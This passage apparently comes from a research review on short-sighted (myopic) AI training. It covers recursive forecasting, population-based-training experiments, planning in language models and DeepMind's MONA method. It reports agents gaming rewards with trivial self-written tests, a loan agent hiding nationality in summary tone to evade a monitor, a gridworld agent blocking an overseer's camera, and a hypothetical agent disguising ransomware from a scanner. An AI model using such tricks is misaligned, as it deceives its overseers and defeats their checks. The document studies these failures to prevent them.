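Hubinger agreed that a model that merely behaves like Bob would not be safe, because its real goal might be something else. The proposal requires a model that actually aims to imitate, and whose objective concerns only its own outputs, not the state of the world. Such a model would have no reason to seize more computers in order to imitate better. Hubinger conceded that HCH, the imaginary tree of people that the model would imitate, is probably not capable enough. A stronger version would ask the model for the hypothesis with the highest score, found by multiplying HCH's initial confidence in the hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. If HCH gives one hypothesis a probability of 60% and another 10%, but the second makes the evidence twenty times as likely, the model should choose the second.

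Both sides accept that someone or something must reason about the distant future. They disagree about whether a system can do this well without acquiring long-run goals of its own. Hubinger has described such a system, but nobody has shown how to train one, and the critics have not proved it impossible.

### Long-range forecasts from a short-sighted model

A more modest aim is to get long-range predictions from a myopic system and leave the planning to people. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) describes in detail the chain of forecasts that Mallen devised. In its hypothetical example, a model called Requiem predicts events a month ahead better than any human. In August its developers ask who will win an election in November, and it gives a polished answer that turns out to be poor. During training, the developers had checked only its short-range forecasts against events. A reward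 model had scored the longer ones immediately, so Requiem had learned to make them look impressive.

The solution is to divide the three months into steps that Requiem does care about:

- On 7 August, the developers ask what it will predict on 7 September about its own October forecast.
- On 7 September, they ask what it will forecast on 7 October, and use the answer to score the August one.
- On 7 October, they ask who will win, and use the answer to score the September one.
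- On 7 November, they score the October forecast against the result.

Suppose that Requiem gives one candidate a 60% chance in August, 66% in September and 72% in October, and that the candidate wins. The August and September forecasts each miss their targets, the next month's forecasts, by 6 percentage points, and the October forecast misses the result by 28. Only the October error depends directly on the election, but it rewards the October model for accuracy, so the September model has to predict an accurate forecast. If the September model assigns equal probability to October figures of 80% and 52%, its best answer under a squared-error penalty is the average, 66%, which is also its own estimate of the candidate's chances. The same reasoning applies in August, so each model can do its best by predicting the election, even though its objective covers only one month.

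The method closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard technique in reinforcement learning that corrects each estimate using the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the August estimate, V(s′) is the September estimate, and α sets the size of the correction. There is no reward r before the election and the discount factor γ is 1, so with an α of 0.5 the August estimate moves from 60% to 63%. Temporal difference learning uses such corrections to make a system more skilful. Recursive forecasting assumes that the model already has the skill and provides an incentive to use it, so it might work even before any such training.

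One reader asked whether this defeats the purpose of myopia, since it builds a far-sighted system out of short-sighted parts. The chain does produce long-range forecasts, but people still decide what to do about them. This makes it less worrying than a combined system that carries out its own plans, as long as the forecasts do not themselves change events.

A forecasting model might help cause the outcome it predicts. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a forecasting model whether their competitors will continue to release new models cautiously over the next six months. The model predicts a race. Each company sees the forecast, decides that holding back alone would be pointless, and speeds up. The forecast comes true mainly because the model made it, and the model earns full reward. Any influential forecaster can have this effect, and a system that also acts between forecasts has more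 ways to cause it. One possible remedy is an LCDT agent, which ignores its influence on other agents, but researchers would have to adapt LCDT for this use.

The chain also depends on the last reward accurately measuring what happened. Otherwise, the models could agree on any answer. If the question is whether AI will take over, a model may predict that the winners will control its final reward and give whatever answer it expects them to reward. Arun therefore recommends the method for events that will be settled well before any takeover. Poor measurements cause a similar problem. If developers ask which safety test will work best, and judge the tests on models they have deliberately misaligned, the forecaster has an incentive to recommend a test that catches those models but misses real misalignment.

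Biases can add up along the chain. Suppose each forecast is three points higher than the model's actual expectation of the next one. October's forecast is then three points too high, September's six and August's nine. Training should reduce this bias, because it can penalise the error at each step. But the method becomes much less reliable if developers train another system to receive good forecasts, since that system may learn to tamper with the final measurement.

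Finally, Requiem has to believe that the developers will score its answers in this way. If it suspects a test, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately. Developers could build trust by consistently keeping their promises to models. One commenter suggested avoiding the wait by training models on past events whose outcomes developers already know but which are too recent to appear in the models' existing training data. This would give quick and accurate feedback on long-range forecasts, but it would solve Requiem's problem only if the model treated real questions about the future like the practice ones.

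## Experiments on whether short-horizon training stays short-sighted

Many of the proposals above assume that developers can make a system short-sighted by rewarding it only for near-term results. To test this, some researchers have trained very simple agents with a discount factor of 0 and checked whether they still give up immediate reward for later reward. Others have looked inside language models, which learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, for signs that they prepare for later tokens.

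These experiments can show that a system represents the future, meaning it holds information about what is coming, or that it cares about the future, meaning it accepts a worse result now for a better one later. Only caring threatens the safety argument, because a system that deceives its trainers has to accept a worse result first. A myopic imitator of the kind Hubinger describes would represent the future in detail without caring about it.

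### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested agents with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on that move and the current one:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
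| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more now than cooperating, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5. Cooperation is the better policy at any discount factor above 0.5. An agent with a discount factor of 0 in effect treats each step as a separate episode, so it should always defect. Defection is the result the researchers want in this test, as pressing the button is in *Open Problems with Myopia*.

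The agent cannot see its previous move, and its whole strategy is a single number that sets how often it defects, so it is too simple to represent the future. The experiment tests only whether the agent comes to care about the future, and only in the limited sense that training might produce behaviour that gives up reward now and gains more later.

Krueger and colleagues found that plain reinforcement learning passed the test. Agents trained with a basic algorithm called REINFORCE and a discount factor of 0 almost always learned to defect.

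The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once to tune settings such as the learning rate. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters every learner's settings. The researchers ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval, and each learner still had a discount factor of 0. Yet many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals allow more chances to copy it.

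REINFORCE favors defecting because it compares individual actions, and defecting always earns more on the current step. Population-based training instead compares whole learners, and each learner's reward on the last step depends partly on its own previous action. A habitual cooperator loses 0.5 by cooperating on the last step but gains 1 from having cooperated on the step before, so it outranks a habitual defector.

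Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single step. The paper's appendix explains this with an example of five learners that all cooperate and get 0, until one switches to defecting. The defector gets 0.5, so the method copies it over another learner. On the next step, the copy gets 0.5 because the previous move was cooperative, but the original defector drops to −0.5. If the example continues, both defectors get −0.5 on the following step while the cooperators still get 0, so the method starts replacing defectors with cooperators. Defection dies out even though the method compares learners on only one step's reward.

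Two further experiments separated the possible causes. The first replaced the copying with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the interval. The learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer time span in the outer layer is therefore enough to make the learners account for later steps again.

The second experiment used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer layer. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent picks at random only 10% of the time and otherwise repeats whichever action looks better. A long run of cooperation earns 0 per step, while a long run of defection earns −0.5. If defecting starts to look better, the agent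 defects repeatedly and earns −0.5 each time, which lowers its estimate for defecting again.

The researchers started the Q-learning agent with a memory of one bad defection and set its previous move to "cooperate". From that start, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and much longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same pattern. Without that start, it always learned to defect. A learner with a discount factor of 0 can therefore fail the test on its own, but the result does not show that such failures are common.

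Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a prediction task. A model makes two predictions, and the best answer for both is 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second increases the model's error now, but it reduces the error at the next step by removing the randomness from the first target. Ordinary training kept the second prediction near 0, while population-based training often pushed it above 0.5.

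### Swapping learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through copies of the environment, so that after each move a learner goes to the next copy and another takes its place. When a learner gives up reward to cooperate, the benefit then goes to its successor, a competitor in the ranking. As long as there are more copies than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own earlier move.

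Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain reinforcement learning in most conditions, but with ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation.

The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, a more realistic setting. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a user will click and puts that article at the top. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. The network can therefore become more accurate either because it has learned about its users or because they have become easier to predict.

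The researchers built these shifts into the simulation and found that population-based training increased them. Over 20 runs, the networks became accurate sooner, the mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and interests moved further overall. This could have been because accurate recommenders influence users more, so the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. Population-based training still produced more change above about 60% accuracy, but it produced less below that. They suggest that only fairly strong networks can exploit the shifts. The pattern appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

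Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The copies of the simulation drift apart as their users change, so a network that moves between them has to serve different audiences. Context swapping needs copies that stay alike, which is hard to arrange when each copy contains real people.

In later discussion of current training methods, one commenter expects the usual action-by-action reinforcement of language models to favour defection. Another, replying to a question under *Open Problems with Myopia*, was more pessimistic, concluding from the experiments that rewarding short-sighted behaviour is very unlikely to produce a myopic system, so developers will probably have to shape its internal mechanism directly. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that setting the discount factor to 0 is not enough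 to ensure myopia if some other part of the process keeps or discards whole learners. Developers of language models also make this kind of selection when they compare several training runs and continue the best one, though with far fewer models and rounds of selection than in these experiments.

### Why later tokens affect earlier computation

A language model's basic training can change the computation at earlier tokens to improve later predictions. This happens even though the training seems as myopic as training can be, since the model makes one prediction at a time and gets a separate error score for each. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes a set of internal values at every token and can use them at later tokens through a mechanism called attention. If the model predicts the tenth token badly, part of the cause may be what it computed at the third, so training also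 adjusts the computation at the third token to improve the tenth prediction.

The total adjustment to the computation at position i is a sum:

∇ᵢℓᵢ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₁ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₂ + …

Here ℓᵢ is the error of the prediction at position i, and ∇ᵢ is how that error changes when the computation at position i changes. The first term improves the current prediction, and the rest improve later ones.

A language model can learn to prepare for later tokens, but training on human-written text doesn't reward it for making those tokens easier to predict, because its guesses never change the text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 forum post, calls such training "consequence-blind" and notes that the label no longer applies when models train on text written by AI. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, where each word the model chooses becomes part of the text it continues.

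### Whether models sacrifice the current token

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways a model's earlier computation can help its later predictions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at one token that is useful only later. In the "breadcrumbs" case, what it computes for the current prediction also helps with later ones. Only pre-caching can make the current prediction worse, because it takes up capacity the model could have used for that prediction.

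To tell these apart, they trained models with every term after the first removed from the sum. Such a model can still use what it computed at earlier tokens, but training never adjusts that computation to improve later predictions. They called this myopic training and measured how much worse the resulting model was than an ordinary one. They also proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, this training converges to a model in which no computation serves later tokens at the expense of the current one.

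The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step the model receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but with probability p it has to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10x) as each number arrives doesn't help with the current answer, but it makes later sums much easier.

Models with ordinary training learned to compute the sines in advance even when p was 1%, which leaves a 90% chance that a given sine will never be needed. Their error, adjusted for how often the sums come up, was between 0.003 and 0.096. Myopically trained models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26 on the same measure, and a model that always answered 0 would score 1.26. A transformer can therefore learn to prepare for later steps when a task demands it, and removing the later terms from training prevents this.

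Ordinary text demands much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained four versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on short passages. Error here is cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the correct token. The last column converts it into a typical probability:

| Version | Error | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
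| Ordinary training | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic training | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Predicts only the current token, using an ordinary model's computation for earlier ones | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| Cannot look at earlier tokens | 5.33 | 0.5% |

Myopic training made the model only slightly worse, although losing access to earlier tokens made it far worse. Most of the useful information from earlier tokens was therefore breadcrumbs, meaning information the model computed for its immediate prediction that also helped with later ones. The myopic model did better at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity on the current token, but fell behind as the passage went on.

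The third version most directly measures how much performance the ordinary model gives up on each token to help with later ones. It never has to prepare for later tokens, because a frozen copy of the ordinary model supplies everything from earlier tokens. If the ordinary model were giving up much, the third version would clearly outperform it, but the difference was only 0.02.

Wu and colleagues also further trained the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using either ordinary or myopic training. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap between the two kinds of training widened with model size. This result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 result because every Pythia model had already had ordinary training. Part of the gap may arise because larger models had more preparation to unlearn.

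Some developers now train models to look ahead on purpose, by having them predict several tokens at once. *LightMTP* (2026) compares several such methods and finds that they make later tokens easier to read from a model's internal values. Past a certain point, further gains in look-ahead make next-token predictions worse, at least in models of the size tested. In GPT-2, by contrast, preparing for later tokens hardly conflicted with predicting the next one.

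### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have chosen the rhyme only on reaching the end of the second line, or settled on "rabbit" before starting it.

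The researchers replaced parts of the model with an approximate copy built from 30 million "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts. At the line break before the second line, they found active features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

To check that these features mattered, they weakened both and strengthened a feature for "green" taken from another poem. Of the tokens they tried, this changed the final word only at the line break. In a wider test on 25 random poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a line that led up to that word, for example by adding a green meadow to a poem about moonlight.

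The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features strengthened features for making comparisons, which led to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model used a different phrase that led to "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their copy of the model missed some plans, or the model sometimes improvised. They also say their methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The 70% success rate shows that a planted plan can steer the line, but it doesn't measure how often the model plans unaided.

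This is strong evidence that the model represents the future and uses that representation to choose its next words, but it does not show that the model has goals about the future. People who write couplets often have a rhyme in mind, so even a system whose only goal was to predict the next word would do better by guessing how the line would end. If the line will probably end in "rabbit", "like" is a more likely next word.

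### Planning in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's internal values, so in 2026 several groups looked for similar planning in models that anyone can download. Their results differ, partly because they set different standards for what counts as a plan.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal values over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with one ending in "sing", but after the change it wrote about "a golden light" instead.

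To check whether the middle of the line also changed, the researchers removed the first line and the last word, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It often chose a word with the new rhyme, which suggests that the rest of the line had led up to it. Questions gave similar results. Steering a model towards an answer beginning with a consonant made it use "a" more often and "an" less often before the answer. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally showed stronger effects.

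Maar and colleagues conclude that such planning is universal, but some of their evidence may not show planning. They could steer the rhyme in every model by changing its internal values at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two groups, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The last word of the first line is the word the model has to rhyme with, so changing the values there may alter its representation of that word rather than a plan for the next line.

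Ma and Rui (2026) separate these possibilities in *Where's the Plan?* by comparing the information present in a model with the information it uses. They trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal values at the line break, and these worked better as models got larger. They then replaced those values with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched up to 63% of lines to the new rhyme. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, even though the classifiers could predict the rhyme from the line break. Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line. From the classifiers alone, a researcher would have concluded that all three models planned the rhyme.

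Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for what counts as planning. The model's internal representation of a planned word must cause it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write words that prepare for it (backward planning). They tested Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently, though smaller ones had weaker versions of the same mechanism. Suppressing the "accountant" features made the model less likely to choose "an".

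Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen could move the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time by changing features at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words had. The models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward. This partly conflicts with Maar and colleagues' findings, though the two groups tested the middle of the line differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, whereas Maar and colleagues removed the rhyming context.

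*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no plan at the line break in four still smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering worked almost only at the last token before the rhyming word, where it could directly affect that word. A word injected at the line break usually became the first word of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing all the internal values at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Claude result, because the models were far smaller and the method for finding features favoured those that produce a word immediately.

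Look-ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded information about much later steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, presented in 2026, found that while models wrote out their reasoning, their activations mainly encoded information about the next small step. A model that writes down its plan has less need to hold it internally, so a short internal horizon does not mean the written plan is short-sighted.

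All these studies of open models test whether models represent the future, and the better ones also test whether models use those representations. None tests whether a model would accept a worse result now for a better one later. *steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a forum post, proposes an experiment to test this. A model chooses between two phrases, one of them offensive, with neutral labels such as "A" and "B" so that the first token of each option is equally ordinary. Some prompts imply that the chosen phrase will be repeated later, and others do not. If the model avoids one phrase more strongly when the prompt implies repetition, it may be accepting a less likely token now to make later ones easier to predict.

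Reinforcement learning might produce such a preference even if basic training does not. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in basic training, a model that fails to plan for "an" still receives the correct word before its next prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, so it may face more pressure to plan. The largest model in their circuit analysis had 14 billion parameters. They recommend monitoring hidden planning as models grow, because a system that could plan without writing anything down could scheme undetected.

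## Experiments with one-step training and an overseer's foresight

An agent that learns only from immediate rewards is of little use for tasks whose early steps earn no reward. The can-collecting robot would never recharge its battery. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, keeps the one-step horizon but has an overseer reward each step according to how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in two language-model tasks and a simple simulated world. They tested whether MONA could prevent reward hacking that the overseer would not detect, and whether the agents would still complete their tasks.

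### Reward hacking in one step or several

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two coordinated steps, such as writing easy tests and then writing a worthless program that passes them. An agent that writes proper tests could still cheat in a single step by writing a program that recognises each test's input and prints the expected answer.

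Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacking much harder to detect because there are far more possible sequences of actions than single actions. An early action can also undermine the evaluation of later ones, as the easy tests do, or lead to situations so unfamiliar that people can no longer judge them.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, but this can teach the agent to hide the behaviour. Suppose an agent learning to make money online starts emailing people ransomware, and the developers penalise it whenever a scanner detects the ransomware in its outgoing code. With ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the ransomware then brings in money later. MONA would reinforce compressing the code only if that step looked useful to the overseer. An overseer has no reason to prefer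 compressed code, so training gives the agent no incentive to learn the trick, even if nobody has thought of it.

### How MONA works

For an action at step t, each method tries to maximise the average value of a different quantity:

Ordinary training: Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

MONA: Rₜ₊₁ + Aₜ

The first is the usual return, with rewards R and discount factor γ. In the second, Aₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects for the rest of the task.

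Suppose the robot's battery is low, and it gets an average reward of 0.5 for searching and 0 for recharging. If the overseer adds an approval of 2 for recharging and 0 for searching, the totals are 2 for recharging and 0.5 for searching, so the robot recharges. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it leads to, because approval based on actual results would bring the later rewards back into training.

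MONA trains each step only on its own reward, whereas many developers reward individual steps but still train the agent to maximise the sum, so an early step can gain from a later reward. Chatbot training is closer to MONA. David Lindner, one of the method's creators, says in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) that developers typically have people rate single responses and train the model on each rating separately. MONA applies the same principle to agents that take many actions.

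Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has a reason to influence, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has a "control incentive" over something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity in the training objective. In ordinary training, an action affects the current state, each state affects the next state and a reward, and all these rewards are part of the objective. The agent therefore has a reason to influence every state and reward until the episode ends. Under MONA, the objective includes only the current reward and approval, so the agent has a reason to influence these and the current state, but not later states or rewards.

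The proof is short because the main difficulty is drawing the right diagram. The theorem applies to an agent whose objective is exactly the one used in training, and a trained network may have a different objective. The theorem also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action, so it does not answer Ngo's objection that a persuasive plan could win approval from its first step.

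### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment imitates work that developers can only partly check, so they rely on the AI system to help define success. In the first step, the agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. In the second step, it sees the problem and its own tests, and writes the program. Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

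An unchanging copy of the same model rates the tests. A test scores 1 if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The rating instructions do not mention thoroughness. To measure true performance, the researchers ran the programs on high-quality tests not used in training.

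Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the program's reward influence how the agent wrote its tests. In ten runs of each method, agents from ordinary training earned higher measured rewards, but agents trained with MONA wrote better programs.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of every word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Leaving out the sorting made the ordinary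 agent's program eight characters shorter, which increased its reward by another 0.016.

An example with partly invented numbers shows why measured reward and true performance moved in opposite directions. Suppose thorough tests get a rating of 0.95 and easy ones 0.90, and that the agent's programs pass 70% of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. In the experiment, the rating for tests counted a tenth as much as the program's reward. Ignoring the penalty for length, the two strategies compare as follows:

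| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward for the tests | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.795 | 1.090 |

Ordinary training compares the totals and favours easy tests. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it compares only the first row, so it favours thorough ones. The agent then has to write programs that solve the problems. Its measured reward is 0.295 lower, so a developer who could see only that reward would wrongly choose the ordinarily trained agent.

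Filan asked why the MONA agent did not write easy tests, since easy tests can be correct. Lindner's main explanation was that the model rating the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The researchers did not try rewarding correctness alone. With such a reward, MONA would not favour either kind of test, and the outcome would depend on the model's initial habits. Lindner considers the imperfect rater a reasonable substitute for a person, who would find ten identical tests odd even without knowing the agent's plan. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least slightly prefers good work to preparation for a hack. But ordinary training used the same rater and still produced hacking, so the rater's scoring alone did not prevent it.

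The researchers also had to make Gemini worse at programming, because it had already had so much training on similar problems that more would not have improved it. They told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Without this instruction, ordinary training still produced multi-step hacking and MONA still did not, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The difference in hacking therefore does not depend on the instruction. The improvement in the MONA agent's programs is weaker evidence, because some of it may come from recovering ability that the instruction had suppressed.

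Some agents also used the single-step hack, writing programs that recognised each test and printed its answer. Agents given ordinary training did this more often. The penalty for long programs discouraged the hack, but MONA itself has no defence against it.

### Loan decisions and hidden nationality

In the second experiment, the same model has to judge loan applications without considering nationality. The researchers generated the applications so that ignoring nationality would cost the agent reward:

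1. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, and "reject" otherwise.
2. They reversed the labels of a random 30%.
3. They made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English.

Cash flow therefore predicts the correct label 70% of the time, and nationality predicts it every time. The agent first summarises an application, then decides after reading only that summary. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while an agent that uses nationality can get 1.

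A monitor, another unchanging copy of Gemini, rates each summary from 0 to 10 for references to nationality, including indirect ones. The agent's reward falls by a tenth of the rating, so openly discussing nationality can lower it by a full point. The monitor sees everything the agent writes, because the agent has no private space for reasoning.

In five runs of each method, agents almost never triggered the monitor, and the average penalty was below 0.002. The MONA agents earned about 0.4. The agents with ordinary training earned more, which should be impossible without knowing the applicants' nationality.

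To confirm the cause, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, leaving the correct answer the same. An agent that decided purely by cash flow would still earn 0.4, while one that decided purely by nationality would get every case wrong and fall from 1 to −1. The ordinary agents' reward dropped sharply, so nationality must have influenced their decisions. The MONA agents' reward hardly changed.

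The ordinary agents conveyed nationality through the tone of their summaries. One applicant, a Welsh teacher, earned $355 a year more than she spent. The agent described her finances favourably and called her profession stable. When the researchers changed her nationality to English, the agent warned that her margin was extremely low and that someone should verify her employment history. Neither summary mentioned nationality. Hiding information in ordinary-looking text is called steganography.

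The hack may not always have taken two steps, because a slanted summary might influence any reader, even one that had not learned to interpret it. To check this, the researchers gave the agents' summaries to an unchanging copy of Gemini and had it make the decisions. Early in ordinary training, the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the slanted summary was enough. Later the agent did much better than the copy, which suggests that the agent had learned to read its own signals. MONA discourages both versions, even the one in which only the summary is a trick, because a slanted summary brings no extra reward until the decision.

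The monitor did not cause the secrecy. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. Ordinary training still produced agents that never mentioned it and conveyed it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality in loan decisions, so it rarely did so and training had little to reinforce. *Do models say what they learn?* describes similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which learned the simple biases its training rewarded, such as approving all Canadian applicants, but rarely gave nationality as a reason. Removing a monitor from training may therefore not be enough to make a model open about its reasoning.

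MONA's success here also depends on the task being simple. The MONA agent gets no reward for including useful facts in its summary, but the applications are short and the summary has no length limit, so it can repeat nearly everything. Lindner expects it to do worse with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also rewards it for including the relevant facts. Filan added that a summary might contain accidental traces of nationality. MONA still rewards the agent for using such traces in its decision, since that takes only one step. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training.

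### An auction without a clear result

In another language-model experiment, ordinary training did not produce the expected hack. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each had a private value for the item, the most it was worth to that agent. The winner's reward was its value minus the price. Each agent had the higher value in half of the auctions, so both could do very well by agreeing to let the agent with the higher value win for a penny.

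Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to lead to such deals because it counted rewards from the whole series. They expected MONA to prevent them by training on one auction at a time. The ordinary agents tried to cooperate. Some told each other their limits, and some signalled a high limit by opening at 0.0001 and a low one by opening at 0.01. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes. Since neither method produced lasting collusion, the experiment provides little evidence about whether MONA would prevent it.

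### A box in front of a camera

Both of the successful language-model tasks have only two steps. Lindner told Filan that the team started with more complex tasks, but that agents at the time rarely found sensible strategies that training could reinforce. Lindner regards the two-step tasks as controlled examples of particular failures and would most like to see tests in realistic settings. The researchers tested longer episodes in a simulated world with no language model.

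An agent moves around a 4×4 grid containing two boxes that it can push. It receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole in one corner and loses 0.01 for every step. The researchers want it to push in only one box. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first as well.

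The second box is worth 1, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5. Hacking therefore earns more than the intended behaviour whenever the agent has time to finish. But blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent trained on one step at a time has a reason to do it only if the overseer approves.

The researchers based the approval on how much reward a program that always behaves as intended could expect from each position. Blocking the camera does not help such a program, so it brings no extra approval. Agents with a one-step horizon pushed in one box and stopped, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

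These first agents calculated the best action exactly. The researchers then repeated the comparison with small neural networks that learned by trial and error, running each method ten times. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, worked out the final rates from the data they released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0% |
| Pushed in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
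| Failed at the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The contrast is large, but it comes from a tiny world and an overseer that already knows how to do the task perfectly. Heath's figures also describe the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

MONA might prevent hacking by leading the agent to explore good strategies early, so that it seldom tries the hack, or by not reinforcing the hack when the agent does try it. The first would be of little help if the model already knew how to hack. In the coding task, agents sometimes tried the multi-step hack under both MONA and ordinary training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

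In a stricter test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training in the gridworld with an agent that always blocked the camera. In all three runs, the agent stopped hacking and learned to push in a single box. This took about as many training steps as learning the task from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack as well as prevent one, at least in a simple world with near-perfect approval. The researchers did not run this test on a language model.

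### One-step tricks and goals from elsewhere

MONA does not prevent single-step tricks such as flattery, but Farquhar and colleagues hope to make them manageable by keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Lindner argues that an agent has fewer ways to fool people in one step than in ten, and that people judging one step start from a situation they still understand. This is convincing when a step is one short message or one click. If a step is a day's work, the overseer may find it as hard to judge as a long series of small steps.

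MONA also changes only the incentives that reinforcement learning creates. A model might acquire a goal another way, such as through its developers' attempts to give it a particular character, and then carry out a multi-step hack that no reward had encouraged. The theorem does not rule this out, and Farquhar and colleagues do not claim MONA guarantees good behaviour.

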